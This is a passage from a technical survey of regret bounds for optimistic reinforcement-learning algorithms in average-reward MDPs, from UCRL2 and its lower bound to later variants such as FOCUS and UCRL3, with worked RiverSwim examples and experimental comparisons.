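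Each additional state makes the fall down the river about seven times as long. On a ten-state river, the constant is about 17 billion. Jaksch and colleagues criticised earlier logarithmic bounds for an additive term that is exponential in the number of states, but on this chain their own term grows exponentially too. The actual regret is much lower, because the proof counts every step of a short episode as a full unit of regret, even while the policy is playing optimally. UCRL2's bound still improves on those earlier results because it holds for every T, not only in the limit, and requires a finite diameter rather than an ergodic MDP.

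The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the square-root bound only late in a run. If we ignore the additive constant and use the printed factor 34², this happens when T exceeds roughly 34² · D²S²A · log(T)/g². That is about when the theorem first guarantees an average regret below g.

The dependence on S and D may also be improvable. Boone directly derived an upper limit of order SA · D³/g² on the smallest multiple of log T that any learner can achieve in a given MDP. UCRL2's bound implies a limit of order S²A · D²/g, which is lower when S is less than D/g. This is the case on the six-state river, where D/g is about 39. Boone believes that SA · D²/g should be possible, which would remove one factor of S from UCRL2's result.

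### Environments that change

Jaksch and colleagues also adapted UCRL2 to environments whose rewards and transition probabilities change abruptly a fixed number of times. Suppose there are ℓ − 1 changes in T steps, and the diameter never exceeds D. If the learner knows ℓ, it can restart UCRL2 at steps ⌈i³/ℓ²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with δ/ℓ² in place of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against the best policy for each period is then at most 65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · DS√(A log(T/δ)). The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. Frequent restarts limit how long the learner relies on outdated data, but make it relearn the environment more often. Intervals of about (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps balance these effects. With eight periods in a million steps, the learner would restart about every 2,500 steps. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, by Ortner,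 Gajane and Auer, later extended the analysis to gradual changes, with a bound that depends on the total amount of change instead of the number of changes.

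## The lower bound and attempts to match it

UCRL2's regret is at most of order DS√(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor. Jaksch and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction. For any learning algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 · log_A S and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps is at least

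0.015 · √(DSAT).

UCRL2's upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), again ignoring the logarithm and constants. This factor is 9.4 for the six-state river and 181 for the 100-state river. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of S and D, which would mean that a better algorithm or a better proof could remove the extra factor.

The condition on D excludes diameters too small for the number of states. With A actions per state, a learner can steer towards only a limited number of states within a few steps, and Jaksch and colleagues show that the diameter of any MDP is at least log_A S − 3.

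### A good action hidden among many

The construction starts from an MDP with two states, a low state where every action gives reward 0 and a high state where every action gives reward 1. In either state, every action moves the learner to the other state with probability q = 4/D and otherwise leaves it in place. The learner therefore spends half its time in each state and averages a reward of 0.5 per step, whatever it does. The construction then changes one action in the low state so that it reaches the high state with probability q + ε. Always choosing that action in the low state raises the average reward by about ε/(4q).

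Jaksch and colleagues make about S/2 copies of this MDP, each with about A/2 such actions in its low state. Only one action in one copy is good, so the learner must find it among n candidates, where n is about SA/4. The remaining actions connect the low states in a tree, which keeps them within a few steps of one another. The longest trip, from the high state of one copy to the high state of another, takes about D/4 steps to leave the first high state, a few to cross the tree and another D/4 to reach the second, so the diameter stays below D.

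The learner can find the good action only by trying the candidates. It needs about q/ε² tries of an action before ε exceeds the typical chance error in the estimated success rate. But it spends only about T/2 steps in low states, which allows T/(2n) tries per candidate. Jaksch and colleagues set

ε = (1/5) · √(qn/T),

so that the learner would need about 50 times as many tries as it has. If ε were much larger, the learner could find the good action, and if it were much smaller, missing the action would cost little. With this choice, missing it costs ε/(4q) per step, or (1/20) · √(nT/q) in total. Since n/q is about DSA/16, the loss is proportional to √(DSAT).

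With S = A = 10, D = 40 and a million steps, there are 20 candidates, q is 0.1 and ε is 0.00028. If the learner divides its tries equally, each candidate gets about 25,000, and the typical error in its estimated success rate is 0.0019, nearly seven times ε. A learner that never uses the good action loses about 707 units of reward.

The proof must also cover learners that divide their tries more cleverly. It first makes the task easier by merging all the low states into one, which lets the learner switch freely between copies. It then compares the learner's behaviour with and without a good action. Without one, the learner chooses an average candidate about T/(2n) times. Making that candidate better by ε changes the observations so little that the expected number of uses rises by at most about T/10. In the example, the learner therefore uses the good action in at most about a quarter of its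 visits to the low state, on average.

The printed constant of 0.015 appears to be too large. A learner that never uses the good action loses at most about 0.0125 · √(DSAT), so this MDP cannot force every learner to lose 0.015 · √(DSAT). The proof establishes a bound of 0.015 · √(nT/q), and since n/q is at most DSA/16, this supports a constant of slightly under 0.004. The order of the bound stays the same.

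The lower bound is consistent with UCRL2's logarithmic bound, which applies to one MDP with a fixed gap. In the lower bound, ε depends on T, so each run length has its own hard MDP, and the gap between the best and second-best average reward shrinks as 1/√T. An algorithm is *minimax optimal* if its guarantee matches the lower bound for the hardest MDP, usually up to logarithmic factors. Its regret may be much smaller on an easier MDP, such as RiverSwim.

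### Reducing the factors of S and D

The hard MDP also suggests where UCRL2's proof is loose. The high state's bias exceeds the low state's by about D/8, but the learner reaches the high state with probability only 4/D per step. The variance of the next state's value is therefore about (4/D) · (D/8)², or D/16. Chance errors typically scale with the square root of this variance, which is of order √D, whereas UCRL2's proof allows for errors of order D at every step.

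In their analysis of UCRL2B, Fruit and colleagues show that the variances over T steps add up to only about DT. A single step's variance can be as large as D²/4, and using that limit for every step would bring back the factor D in the regret bound.

To see why, let w be the values centred as in UCRL2's proof, so that they lie between −D/2 and D/2. By the Bellman equation, the expected change in w at one step is at most about 1, because it offsets the difference between that step's reward and the average reward. The variance of w at the next state is then at most about D plus the expected rise in w². Over an episode, the rises in w² add up to the difference between its values at the last and first states. On the six-state river, with the true bias as w, the variance never exceeds 0.63 per step, whereas D²/4 is 54.

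The resulting bound for UCRL2B is of order

√(DΓSAT) + D²S²A,

where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, and both terms have further logarithmic factors. On RiverSwim, Γ is 3, so the first term is within a factor of √3 of the lower bound's order, however long the river. If an action can lead to every state, Γ equals S and a gap of √S remains. The second term does not grow with √T, but it is large. For the six-state river and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the first until about 330 million steps. UCRL2's own bound has no such second term, but it has a larger constant.

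Tossou and colleagues claim that UCRL-V closes the remaining gap. It uses intervals for every set of next states and changes when an episode ends. An episode now ends when the relative increases in all pairs' visit counts add up to 1, for example when two pairs have each had 50 per cent more visits, rather than when the count of one pair doubles. They credit this rule with helping to remove a factor of √S. The number of episodes has the same upper limit as UCRL2's.

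Their abstract gives the regret as of order √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors, but the theorem has an extra factor of min{ln(D + 1), S} under the root and a leading constant of 1,024. On the six-state river, this bound falls below T only after about 180 billion steps, compared with about 410 million for UCRL2.

Later work does not seem to accept UCRL-V's claimed bound. Boone and Zhang write that the algorithms which tightened UCRL2's confidence sets never achieved a regret bound better than S√(DAT), and they present their own as the first efficiently computable algorithm with minimax optimal regret. Zamir and colleagues also describe Boone and Zhang's algorithm as the only one of this kind before their own. Both papers omit UCRL-V from their comparison tables, which they describe as incomplete, and there is no reason for the omission in either table. There seems to be no published refutation,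 so UCRL-V's bound is best treated as unconfirmed.

### Replacing the diameter by the span

The other approach replaces D with the span of the bias function. In the hard MDP, the span is about D/8, so the same construction gives a lower bound of order √(span · SAT).

UCRL2's proof cannot simply replace the true diameter D with the true span. It shows that values in the optimistic model differ by at most D, but that difference may exceed the true span. Jaksch and colleagues named this as the main obstacle, because it was unclear how the spans of the optimistic and true models were related.

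REGAL, which Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari published in 2009, avoids the problem by limiting the span of the optimistic model. Its regret is of order span · S√(AT), but it requires an upper limit on the true span. Without one, it can try increasing limits, which adds another factor of √S to the regret. Its planning step also has no known efficient algorithm.

Jaksch and colleagues report that Bartlett and Tewari also derived a lower bound proportional to the span instead of its square root. Later upper bounds of order √(span · SAT) contradict that lower bound for large spans and long runs.

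SCAL (2018) made the idea computable. After each planning update, it caps every value at the smallest value plus a chosen limit H. This *span clipping* gives the same order of regret as REGAL, but H still has to be at least the true span.

In the six-state river, where the span is 6.31, a planner underestimates the reward from swimming upstream if H is too small. Even with the exact model, clipping at H = 3 gives an estimate of 3/14.72, or 0.204 per step, compared with the true figure of 0.429. Below H = 0.74, the estimate is less than the 0.05 per step available in state 1, so the planner stays there. If H is far too large, clipping has little effect and the guarantee gets worse.

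EBF, by Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji (2019), was the first algorithm to reach √(span · SAT). It estimates differences in bias from the learner's own trips between states. On the six-state river, for example, the reward that an optimal swimmer forgoes on the way from state 1 to state 6 averages 6.31, which is the difference in bias between those states. A learner that plays imperfectly gets a less accurate estimate, because its regret during the trip adds to the difference. EBF uses these estimates to exclude models, but it must be given an upper bound on the span in advance, and its planning step is not efficiently computable.

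Boone and Zhang removed both requirements with PMEVI-DT. (The name stands for projected mitigated extended value iteration with the doubling trick.) It also estimates differences in bias, and it changes extended value iteration in two ways:

- **Projection** lowers the planner's values until the differences between them agree with the estimated differences in bias.
- **Mitigation** limits how much the optimistic transitions can raise the expected value of the next state. The result may exceed the value computed from the estimated transitions only by a Bernstein margin, which takes account of what the learner knows about the bias.

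In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts to swim right from state 2, UCRL2's planner raises the expected value of the next state from 1.14 to 4.17. Mitigation would limit this value to 1.14 plus the margin, even if the plausible set allowed a higher one.

PMEVI-DT can therefore use UCRL2's original L1 sets and still achieve a regret of order √(span · SAT · log(SAT)). Boone and Zhang conclude that the choice of confidence set matters little for this result. With UCRL2's sets, the method takes on the order of DS³AT operations, so it is efficient in theory.

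### How soon the optimal order applies

The regret bound for PMEVI-DT has a second term of order

span · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20).

This term grows almost as fast as √T, so it stays larger than the first term until T is very large. As Zamir and colleagues point out, the total reaches the optimal order only when T is at least span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰, which is about 10⁴⁵ steps on the six-state river.

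Their own algorithm, FOCUS, appeared in March 2026 and greatly reduces this number. It replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one. The discount factor, 1 − 1/T, is so close to 1 that the change adds at most twice the span to the regret. FOCUS uses the estimated transitions and adds a Bernstein bonus to each action's value, instead of searching a set of models. It then clips the values as SCAL does.

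Whenever the number of visits to a state-action pair reaches a power of two, FOCUS repeats the planning update until the values converge. Earlier algorithms of this type made only one update per step. With a discount factor so close to 1, their values would stay near their very high starting point long after the data had ruled it out.

If the span is known, the regret of FOCUS is of order √(span · SAT) + span · S²A. If the span is unknown, FOCUS sets the clipping limit to √(T/(S³A)), which exceeds any span as T grows. The regret is of order √((span + 1) · SAT) once T is at least span² · S³A.

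The table compares the bounds without their constants and logarithms. The last two columns apply them to the six-state river.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Needs the span? | Efficiently computable? | Factor before √T | Optimal order from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | No | Yes | 125 | – |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | No | Yes | 23 | – |
| UCRL-V (unconfirmed) | √(DSAT) | No | Yes | 13 | – |
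| REGAL | span · S√(AT) | Yes | No | 54 | – |
| SCAL | span · S√(AT) | Yes | Yes | 54 | – |
| EBF | √(span · SAT) | Yes | No | 8.7 | 4 trillion |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | 8.7 | 10⁴⁵ |
| FOCUS | √(span · SAT) | No | Yes | 8.7 | 17,000 (2,700 with the span) |

As of the end of 2026, √(span · SAT) is the best worst-case bound, and only its constants and logarithmic factors can still be improved. FOCUS achieves this bound with the shortest known initial phase.

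The 17,000 steps for FOCUS are not a forecast of how soon it would perform well. If it knows the span of the six-state river and runs for a million steps with δ = 0.05, the bonus for a state-action pair stays above 1, the largest possible reward per step, until the pair has been visited about 9,400 times. FOCUS also needs to know T in advance, and its planning step uses the true mean rewards, which UCRL2 has to learn.

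No algorithm can avoid an initial phase of high regret on every MDP. Zamir and colleagues show that, for any algorithm, there is an MDP with diameter at most D in which the expected regret is at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32. They also prove that if an algorithm is not given the span, the second term in its regret bound must grow at least as fast as the square of the span. For FOCUS with a known span, that term grows only in proportion to the span.

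Their example uses two environments that differ in a single action. In both, the learner starts in state 1. Staying there gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while trying to leave gives no reward and leads to state 2 with probability 1/B. Trying to stay in state 2 gives a reward of 1. In one environment, the learner can remain there forever, so the span is B. In the other, it goes straight back to state 1, and the span is 0.5.

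A learner that wants low regret in the first environment has to visit state 2, which takes B attempts on average. In the second environment, it loses about B/2 units of reward on these attempts, or about 500 when B = 1,000, only to find out that state 2 is useless. A learner that knew the span was at most 0.5 could stay in state 1 from the start.

The square comes from choosing B as a large multiple of √T. If the second term grew more slowly than the square of the span, the guarantee would still require regret well below T in the first environment, so the learner would have to look for state 2. In the second environment, that search would add more regret than the guarantee allows. When the term grows as the square, the guarantee for the first environment is no longer below T, and the learner may ignore state 2.

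### Bounds for particular environments

Many environments are easier than the hardest one with the same S, A and span. Bourel and colleagues capture part of this with the *local diameter* D_s of a state s, which is the expected number of steps for the hardest trip between two states the learner can reach from s in one step. In the middle of RiverSwim, that trip goes from one state below s to one state above it and takes at most 6.67 expected steps, however long the river, whereas the ordinary diameter rises from 14.7 with six states to 328 with 100.

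UCRL3's regret is of order

( D + √( Σ max(D_s² · L(s, a), 1) ) ) · √( T · log(√T/δ) ).

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and L(s, a) is the square of the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over the next states. L(s, a) is zero for an action whose outcome is certain, and it is always less than the number of possible next states. For swimming right in mid-river, it is 1.40.

Bourel and colleagues compared the factors that multiply √(T log(T/δ)) in several bounds, leaving out the constants. For six states, the factor is 125 for UCRL2 and 30 for UCRL3. For 100 states, it is about 46,400 for UCRL2 and 408 for UCRL3. UCRL2B's factor includes an extra √(log T), so it grows with T. At T = 100, it is already 39 for six states and 775 for 100 states.

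These figures omit a term in UCRL3's bound that grows as the cube root of T. On the six-state river, that term is about 1.4 million after a million steps, more than three times the best policy's expected total reward. In the MDP used to prove the lower bound, the local and ordinary diameters are the same, so UCRL3's bound does not contradict the lower bound.

The maximum expected hitting cost, described alongside UCRL2's proof, lies between the span and the diameter. On RiverSwim it equals the diameter, so only the local diameter helps there.

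The regret bound for FOCUS is also smaller when transitions are less random. Its main term is √(Var · SA), where Var is the total variance of the next state's value along the learner's path. In a deterministic MDP, Var is zero and the regret hardly grows with T. On the six-state river, Var is at most about 0.63T, so the factor before √T falls from 8.7 to about 2.7. Talebi and Maillard had earlier proved a variance-dependent bound for KL-UCRL in ergodic MDPs, but it contains a term of order D√T even when every transition is deterministic.

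The number of states can also matter less than the general bounds suggest. RiverSwim is a *birth-and-death process*, in which each step moves the learner by at most one state along a line. A learner that always swims right spends about 92 per cent of its time in the last two states. Below those two, down to state 2, each state gets a seventh as many visits as the state above it.

UCRL2's proof bounds the sum of the square roots of the visit counts by √(SAT), which is 14.1 · √T on a 100-state river. For this learner, the sum is at most 1.78 · √T on a river of any length. With Bernstein intervals, whose main term depends on Γ instead of S, this part of the bound becomes nearly independent of the number of states. The regret from exploring the river before the learner settles on the best policy still grows with the river's length.

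In a fixed communicating MDP, Boone's 2025 algorithm has expected regret K · log T plus terms that grow more slowly as T increases. Boone and Maillard had already shown that no algorithm can have a smaller K if its regret grows more slowly than every power of T in all the MDPs it might face.

K measures the least regret needed to rule out every *confusing* model. Such a model matches the true MDP on all state-action pairs that an optimal policy keeps using, but none of the true MDP's optimal policies is optimal in it. To rule one out, the learner has to try other pairs, and each try provides more evidence when the two models differ more on that pair.

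In one confusing model of the six-state river, swimming left in state 1 leads to state 6 with probability 0.06. This probability is just high enough to make swimming left as good as swimming right, because a jump to state 6 is worth 6.31 and swimming left otherwise loses 0.379 per step. Each try provides −ln(1 − 0.06), or 0.062, of evidence against this model, so the learner needs about 16 · log T tries to rule it out, which add 6.1 · log T to the regret. Repeating the calculation for swimming left in the other states gives K ≈ 22, or a regret of about 310 at a million steps. The calculation assumes that the learner does not know which transitions are possible. The corresponding factor in UCRL2's logarithmic bound is about 48 million.

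The learner cannot simply compute K from its estimates, because K can jump when the MDP changes only slightly. Boone therefore uses a regularised version, which the learner can estimate from its data to any precision.

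## Why UCRL2 is slow to find reward in small environments

The six-state river has only 12 state-action pairs, yet UCRL2's regret theorem guarantees nothing there for the first 410 million steps. With D = 14.72, S = 6, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is

34 · 14.72 · 6 · √( 2T · log(20T) ) ≈ 3,003 · √( 2T · log(20T) ).

After a million steps the regret bound is 17.4 million, although no learner can lose more than one unit per step. The bound falls below T at 410 million steps, but even then it is too weak to rule out a learner that collects nothing. Such a learner has a regret of 0.429T, and the bound falls below this value at about 2.4 billion steps. A swimmer who stays in state 1 and collects 0.05 per step is compatible with the theorem until about 3.1 billion steps.

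These figures measure how loose the proof is, not how fast the algorithm learns. If the terms of the proof are kept separate instead of rounded up into the constant 34, the bound falls below T sooner, at about 31 million steps. Experiments show a much larger gap between the bound and the actual regret. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) reports 50 simulations of UCRL2 on a six-state RiverSwim without resets, with δ = 0.05. The total regret after 100,000 steps was 3,640, whereas the theorem allows 5.1 million.

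Better proofs can also lower the bound for an unchanged algorithm. Talebi and Maillard re-analysed KL-UCRL and computed the main terms of the old and new bounds on rivers of various lengths, slightly modified so that every policy visits every state. They found a massive improvement over the original analysis. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) proves that UCRL2's regret on a class of chains is of order √(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. That result need not carry over to RiverSwim. (Comparisons of bounds also need some care. Bourel and colleagues give UCRL2's factor as D√(SA) in their text, which would be 51 for six states, but the 124.9 in their table follows the correct formula, DS√A.)

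The theorem's bound is loose, but it does rule out permanent failure in a communicating MDP. The regret of a learner that earned 0.05 per step forever would eventually exceed the bound, so with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's failure on RiverSwim is temporary. Where some states are unreachable, the failure can be permanent. Not every algorithm has a guarantee like this for communicating MDPs. *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* reports that POLITEX and MDP-OOMD, which assume an ergodic MDP, did not achieve sublinear regret in its RiverSwim experiments.

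### When every action seems to reach the reward

UCRL2 starts slowly because, in the most favourable model, an action leads straight to the best state as long as its transition radius is 2 or more. On the river, swimming left then looks as good as swimming right for reaching state 6.

Because the routes don't differ, UCRL2 compares only immediate rewards. In each state, it picks the action with the higher plausible reward, much as a bandit learner would. Suppose that by step 1,000 it has tried each action 100 times in state 1. The highest plausible reward is 0.73 for swimming left and 0.68 for swimming right, so it swims left. After about 17 more tries of swimming left, the two values are equal again. In the middle of the river, neither action has ever given a reward, so UCRL2 picks the one it has tried less.

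UCRL2 therefore swims in each direction about equally often over time, much like the coin-tossing learner, which needs about 735 steps on average to reach state 6. Because UCRL2 keeps its policy fixed during an episode, its moves come in blocks, and a block can take it to state 6 early by chance, even though it is not yet targeting that state.

The learner starts to prefer swimming upstream once its estimates for the bottom of the river are much more precise than those for the next stretch. In this example, the learner is at step 5,000, has tried each action 150 times in state 2, and cannot yet rule out a reward of 1 in state 6. The table shows how much less total reward the swimmer would collect on average, under the most favourable model, by starting in state 1 instead of state 6.

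| Tries of each action in state 1 | Imagined chance of a jump to state 6 | Loss if swimming left | Loss if swimming right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 600 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

In the model, both actions have the same chance of a jump. If the jump fails, swimming left leaves the swimmer in state 1, while swimming right leads to state 2, where the data are so thin that the model allows a jump with probability 1 at the next step. At 300 tries, this advantage is too small to outweigh the 0.05 reward for swimming left. At about 400 tries it is large enough, and the learner starts swimming right.

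Something similar has to happen in the states above, and since each state-action pair needs a few hundred visits, this phase should take a few thousand steps on the six-state river. The total regret of 3,640 fits this estimate. If that river had the transition probabilities used here, a learner earning no reward would reach that regret in about 8,500 steps, so the initial period without reward cannot have been longer than that on average.

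### Reaching the reward, returning to it and exploring further

The first visit to state 6 barely changes UCRL2's plan, because the observed reward of 1 matches the reward already in the most favourable model. The learner still does not know that swimming right is the way back to state 6. When the current carries it down to state 5, both actions there seem certain to return it to state 6 until it has tried each about 285 times (at step 10,000).

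Finding the reward is therefore different from exploiting it, but the two are hard to tell apart in a plot of regret. If a learner collects nothing, its regret rises by ρ*, or 0.429, per step. If it stays in state 1 and swims left, its regret rises by 0.379 per step. A learner that swims each way half of the time visits state 6, but spends only 0.3 per cent of its steps there. It earns about 0.015 per step, nine tenths of it from the small reward in state 1, and its regret rises by 0.414 per step. Published comparisons report regret rather than the time of the first visit to state 6, so a steep early section may mean either that the learner has not found the reward or that it cannot yet return to it reliably.

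Later the learner does return reliably, but it continues to test the other direction. This is where the persistent bonus on impossible transitions does its damage. At a million steps, half of the transition radius is

½ · √( 84 · log(80 · 10⁶) / N ) = 19.55/√N,

so it takes about 153,000 visits to bring the imagined chance of a jump below 5 per cent. For all 12 pairs together that would be 1.8 million visits, more than the length of the run.

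Five per cent is close to the jump probability of 0.06 at which swimming left becomes exactly as good as swimming right in state 1. In the other states swimming left is worse by a larger margin, so UCRL2 can reject it sooner. The next table gives estimates of how many times UCRL2 must try swimming left in each state before that action's optimistic value falls below that of swimming right. The estimates also allow for the reward radius and assume that the learner knows the rest of the river exactly.

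| State | Cost of one try | Tries needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 121,000 | 45,800 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 13,300 | 15,200 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 4,500 | 7,900 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 2,500 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 380 | 700 |

The losses add up to about 76,000 units of reward, or 18 per cent of what the best policy earns in a million steps. State 1 accounts for more than half, because a single mistake there loses little reward and UCRL2 needs a lot of data to detect it. These figures are rough, because in a real run the learner is also uncertain about swimming right, and the doubling rule can make it overshoot. The losses may also be spread over a much longer period, since a learner that has settled near the top rarely returns to state 1. When it does, it may still have a long series of tests to make, which is one source of the late periods of bad play that *Logarithmic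 Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* recorded.

### Experiments with UCRL2 and its variants

Filippi and colleagues compared UCRL2 with KL-UCRL on three kinds of environment. They ran each algorithm 20 times and chose constants so that the regret bounds hold with probability 0.95. The first environment was the six-state RiverSwim. The second was SixArms, which has a central state and six outer states. Each of the six actions in the central state leads to a different outer state with its own probability, and otherwise the learner stays in the centre. In an outer state, some actions keep the learner there and earn that state's reward, and the others return it to the centre. The third kind was random environments with ten states and five actions, in which each state was connected to five others on average.

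KL-UCRL had lower average regret than UCRL2 on RiverSwim and SixArms. Filippi and colleagues attribute this largely to the bonus UCRL2 gives to impossible transitions. The SixArms result supports their explanation because both algorithms knew the rewards in advance in that environment, so they could differ only in how they handled transitions.

However, KL-UCRL's set is also much smaller than UCRL2's, so these tests do not show how much of the gain comes from the set's shape. On the six-state river with T = 10,000, every distribution in KL-UCRL's set lies within an L1 distance of √(166/N) of the estimate, while UCRL2 allows √(1,142/N). Testing a version of UCRL2 with an equally small L1 radius would have helped separate the effect of shape from that of size.

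Bourel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with UCRL2, KL-UCRL, UCRL2B and UCRL3. All four used δ = 0.05 and the same rule for breaking ties. The environments were:

- RiverSwim with 6 and 25 states, averaged over 50 runs;
- two gridworlds with 20 and 55 states and four directions of movement, where a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the learner in place or pushes it sideways;
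- one randomly generated environment with 100 states and three actions.

In the gridworlds the learner starts in the upper-left corner, and only the lower-right corner has a reward. After reaching it, the learner goes back to the start. UCRL3 had the lowest regret in every environment, and Bourel and colleagues put its burn-in phase at about a tenth of UCRL2's. (Their text and captions disagree about which gridworld plot is which, but this does not affect the ranking, since UCRL3 came first in both.)

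The plots have a logarithmic vertical axis, so the height of a curve is more informative than its shape. If regret grows at a constant 0.429 per step, it rises from 4,290 at step 10,000 to 42,900 at step 100,000 and 429,000 at step one million. With time on a linear horizontal axis, this constant growth seems to level off, although the learner has learned nothing.

Maillard's slides show the same experiments, and their axes limit how long the burn-in could have lasted. For the six-state river, the regret axis for a million-step run ends below 100,000. Regret grows by 0.429 per step without reward, so UCRL2 can have spent at most 233,000 steps that way and must have collected most of the available reward during the rest of the run. The estimate of 76,000 above is within this limit.

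On the 25-state river, the runs lasted ten million steps and the regret axis extends to a million, so at least one of the algorithms lost on the order of a million units. A learner that received no reward would lose that much in about 2.3 million steps. The theorem's regret bound for this river exceeds the number of steps, T, until T reaches about 260 billion.

The regret axes for the gridworlds end below a million after ten million steps, but even a learner that never found the reward would stay within that range. The shortest route to the reward is 8 moves in the smaller grid and 14 in the larger one. Since a step brings the learner at most 0.8 moves closer on average, a round trip takes at least 11 steps in the smaller grid and 18.5 in the larger one. Even the best policy can therefore collect at most about 910,000 units of reward in the smaller grid and 540,000 in the larger one.

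### Why a few dozen states are enough

A larger environment has more state-action pairs, and each pair needs more visits before its transition set begins to rule out some transition probabilities. The time until this has happened for every pair therefore grows roughly as S²A. The table gives this time for the environments of Bourel and colleagues, generously assuming that the learner can spread its visits evenly.

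| Environment | States | Actions | Steps before every set excludes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 3,100 |
| RiverSwim | 25 | 2 | 68,000 |
| Small gridworld | 20 | 4 | 92,000 |
| Large gridworld | 55 | 4 | 790,000 |
| Random | 100 | 3 | 2.0 million |

A real learner cannot spread its visits evenly. In the large gridworld, for example, UCRL2 must learn that it cannot stay in the rewarding corner. All four actions there send it back to the start, but UCRL2 must try each one more than 3,000 times before the confidence set excludes staying with probability 1. With at least 18.5 steps per round trip, this would take about 250,000 steps even if the learner always took the shortest route. Until then, the most favourable model includes a way to collect a reward of 1 at every step.

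Narrower radii reduce regret but do not remove the burn-in. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence*, Asadi, Talebi and colleagues (2019) compared UCRL2-L with C-UCRL. UCRL2-L is a version of UCRL2 with tighter L1 radii that are valid at all times at once, and it has lower regret than the original. C-UCRL pools data from state-action pairs whose transition probabilities are the same apart from the names of the next states. They used river environments with 25 and 50 states, in which every policy reaches every state, with 100 runs each.

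In theory, C-UCRL's regret should be lower than UCRL2-L's by a factor of √(SA/6) when it knows the six groups of equivalent state-action pairs in advance. With 25 states, the predicted factor was 2.9, and the experimental result matched it. With 50 states, the predicted factor was 4.1, but the measured factor was about 8. Asadi and colleagues attribute the difference to a long burn-in phase of UCRL2-L. If they are right, the burn-in roughly doubled UCRL2-L's regret.

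The radii suggest a reason for this, which is that a transition set may exclude the most extreme models early and still be far too wide for the algorithm to tell a good action from a bad one. With 50 states, UCRL2-L's set begins to exclude distributions after only 23 visits, whereas the original UCRL2 needs about 3,200 at step one million. But UCRL2-L still needs about 9,400 visits per pair, or 940,000 for all 100 pairs, to bring the imagined chance of a jump below 5 per cent.

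An optimal worst-case bound does not shorten the burn-in either. On a five-state river, Boone and Zhang replaced the planner of several existing algorithms with their own, the main ingredient of their minimax optimal method. The results were almost identical, because the learner's estimates of the bias differences were still too imprecise to constrain the plan. On a three-state river, they then told the learner in advance that each state is worth at least c more than the one below it, with c between 0 and 2, and this greatly reduced the burn-in. Asadi and colleagues also found that known structure helped a lot on an ordinary 25-state river and a 49-state gridworld, but C-UCRL did slightly worse than UCRL2-L when it had to learn the groups from data.

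Both the environment and UCRL2 itself contribute to the delay. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish the difficulty of visiting all the states from the difficulty of finding a good policy with the data obtained. Their benchmark, Colosseum, uses environments chosen to differ in theoretical measures of hardness, and five algorithms with theoretical guarantees did worse in the harder ones. But the hardness of an environment is the same for every learner, and UCRL3's burn-in was about a tenth of UCRL2's in the same environments, so most of UCRL2's delay there must come from the algorithm.

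Bourel and colleagues credit both of UCRL3's main changes, the tighter intervals and the restriction on next states. They point out that UCRL3 also beats UCRL2B, which already has Bernstein intervals. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction, because UCRL3's intervals are also tighter than UCRL2B's, and the plots include no algorithm with only one of the two changes.

### Is it fair to shrink the radii by hand?

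One remedy is to multiply UCRL2's radii by a constant below 1. The number of visits needed to reject an action falls with the square of that constant, so halving the radii cuts the visits to a quarter. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) reports a similar change to UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. UCBVI adds a bonus to the value of each action instead of searching a set of models, and a more careful proof allowed a bonus smaller by a factor of √2. The proven regret bound improved by a factor of only 5/4, but on a five-state RiverSwim with restarts every ten steps, regret fell by a factor of 1.87 over four runs, close to the factor of 2 that squaring √2 would suggest.

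In that case the smaller bonus came with a proof. For UCRL2 on the six-state river, one can also justify a considerable cut. With a quarter of the transition radius, Weissman's inequality limits the chance that the estimate for one pair fails after n visits to 62 · (80n)^(−2.625). Summing over all visit counts and all 12 pairs gives

12 · 62 · Σ (80n)^(−2.625) ≈ 0.01.

The true transition probabilities therefore stay within the smaller sets at all times with probability about 99 per cent. Halving the reward radius adds only about 0.001 to the chance of failure. With both cuts, the total chance of failure is still well below δ = 0.05, so the regret proof still works, and these cuts remove only slack in the original derivation. The number of visits needed to bring the imagined jump below 5 per cent falls from 153,000 to about 9,600.

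With only a tenth of the original radius, Weissman's inequality still limits the chance of failure at step one million to about 3 per cent for one state-action pair at one visit count, but the sum of these bounds over all visit counts is far above 1. The planner's predicted reward is then no longer guaranteed to be at least about as high as ρ*, which the rest of the proof requires. The learner might reject the route upstream after some bad luck and settle for a reward of 0.05 per step. It might also do very well on RiverSwim, but that would be weak evidence of how it would perform in environments with rarer transitions or noisier rewards.

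Even UCRL3's experiments include an adjustment of this kind. When all n tries of an action had led to the same state, Bourel and colleagues considered the usual lower limit on that state's probability too cautious and replaced it. The printed replacement is (1/2)^n, which would make the interval far too wide after many tries, so they probably meant 1 − (1/2)^n. If so, ten tries of swimming left in state 1 would limit the combined probability of all other next states to 0.001. UCRL3's proven intervals still allow a probability of 0.22 for a single unobserved state after 100 tries.

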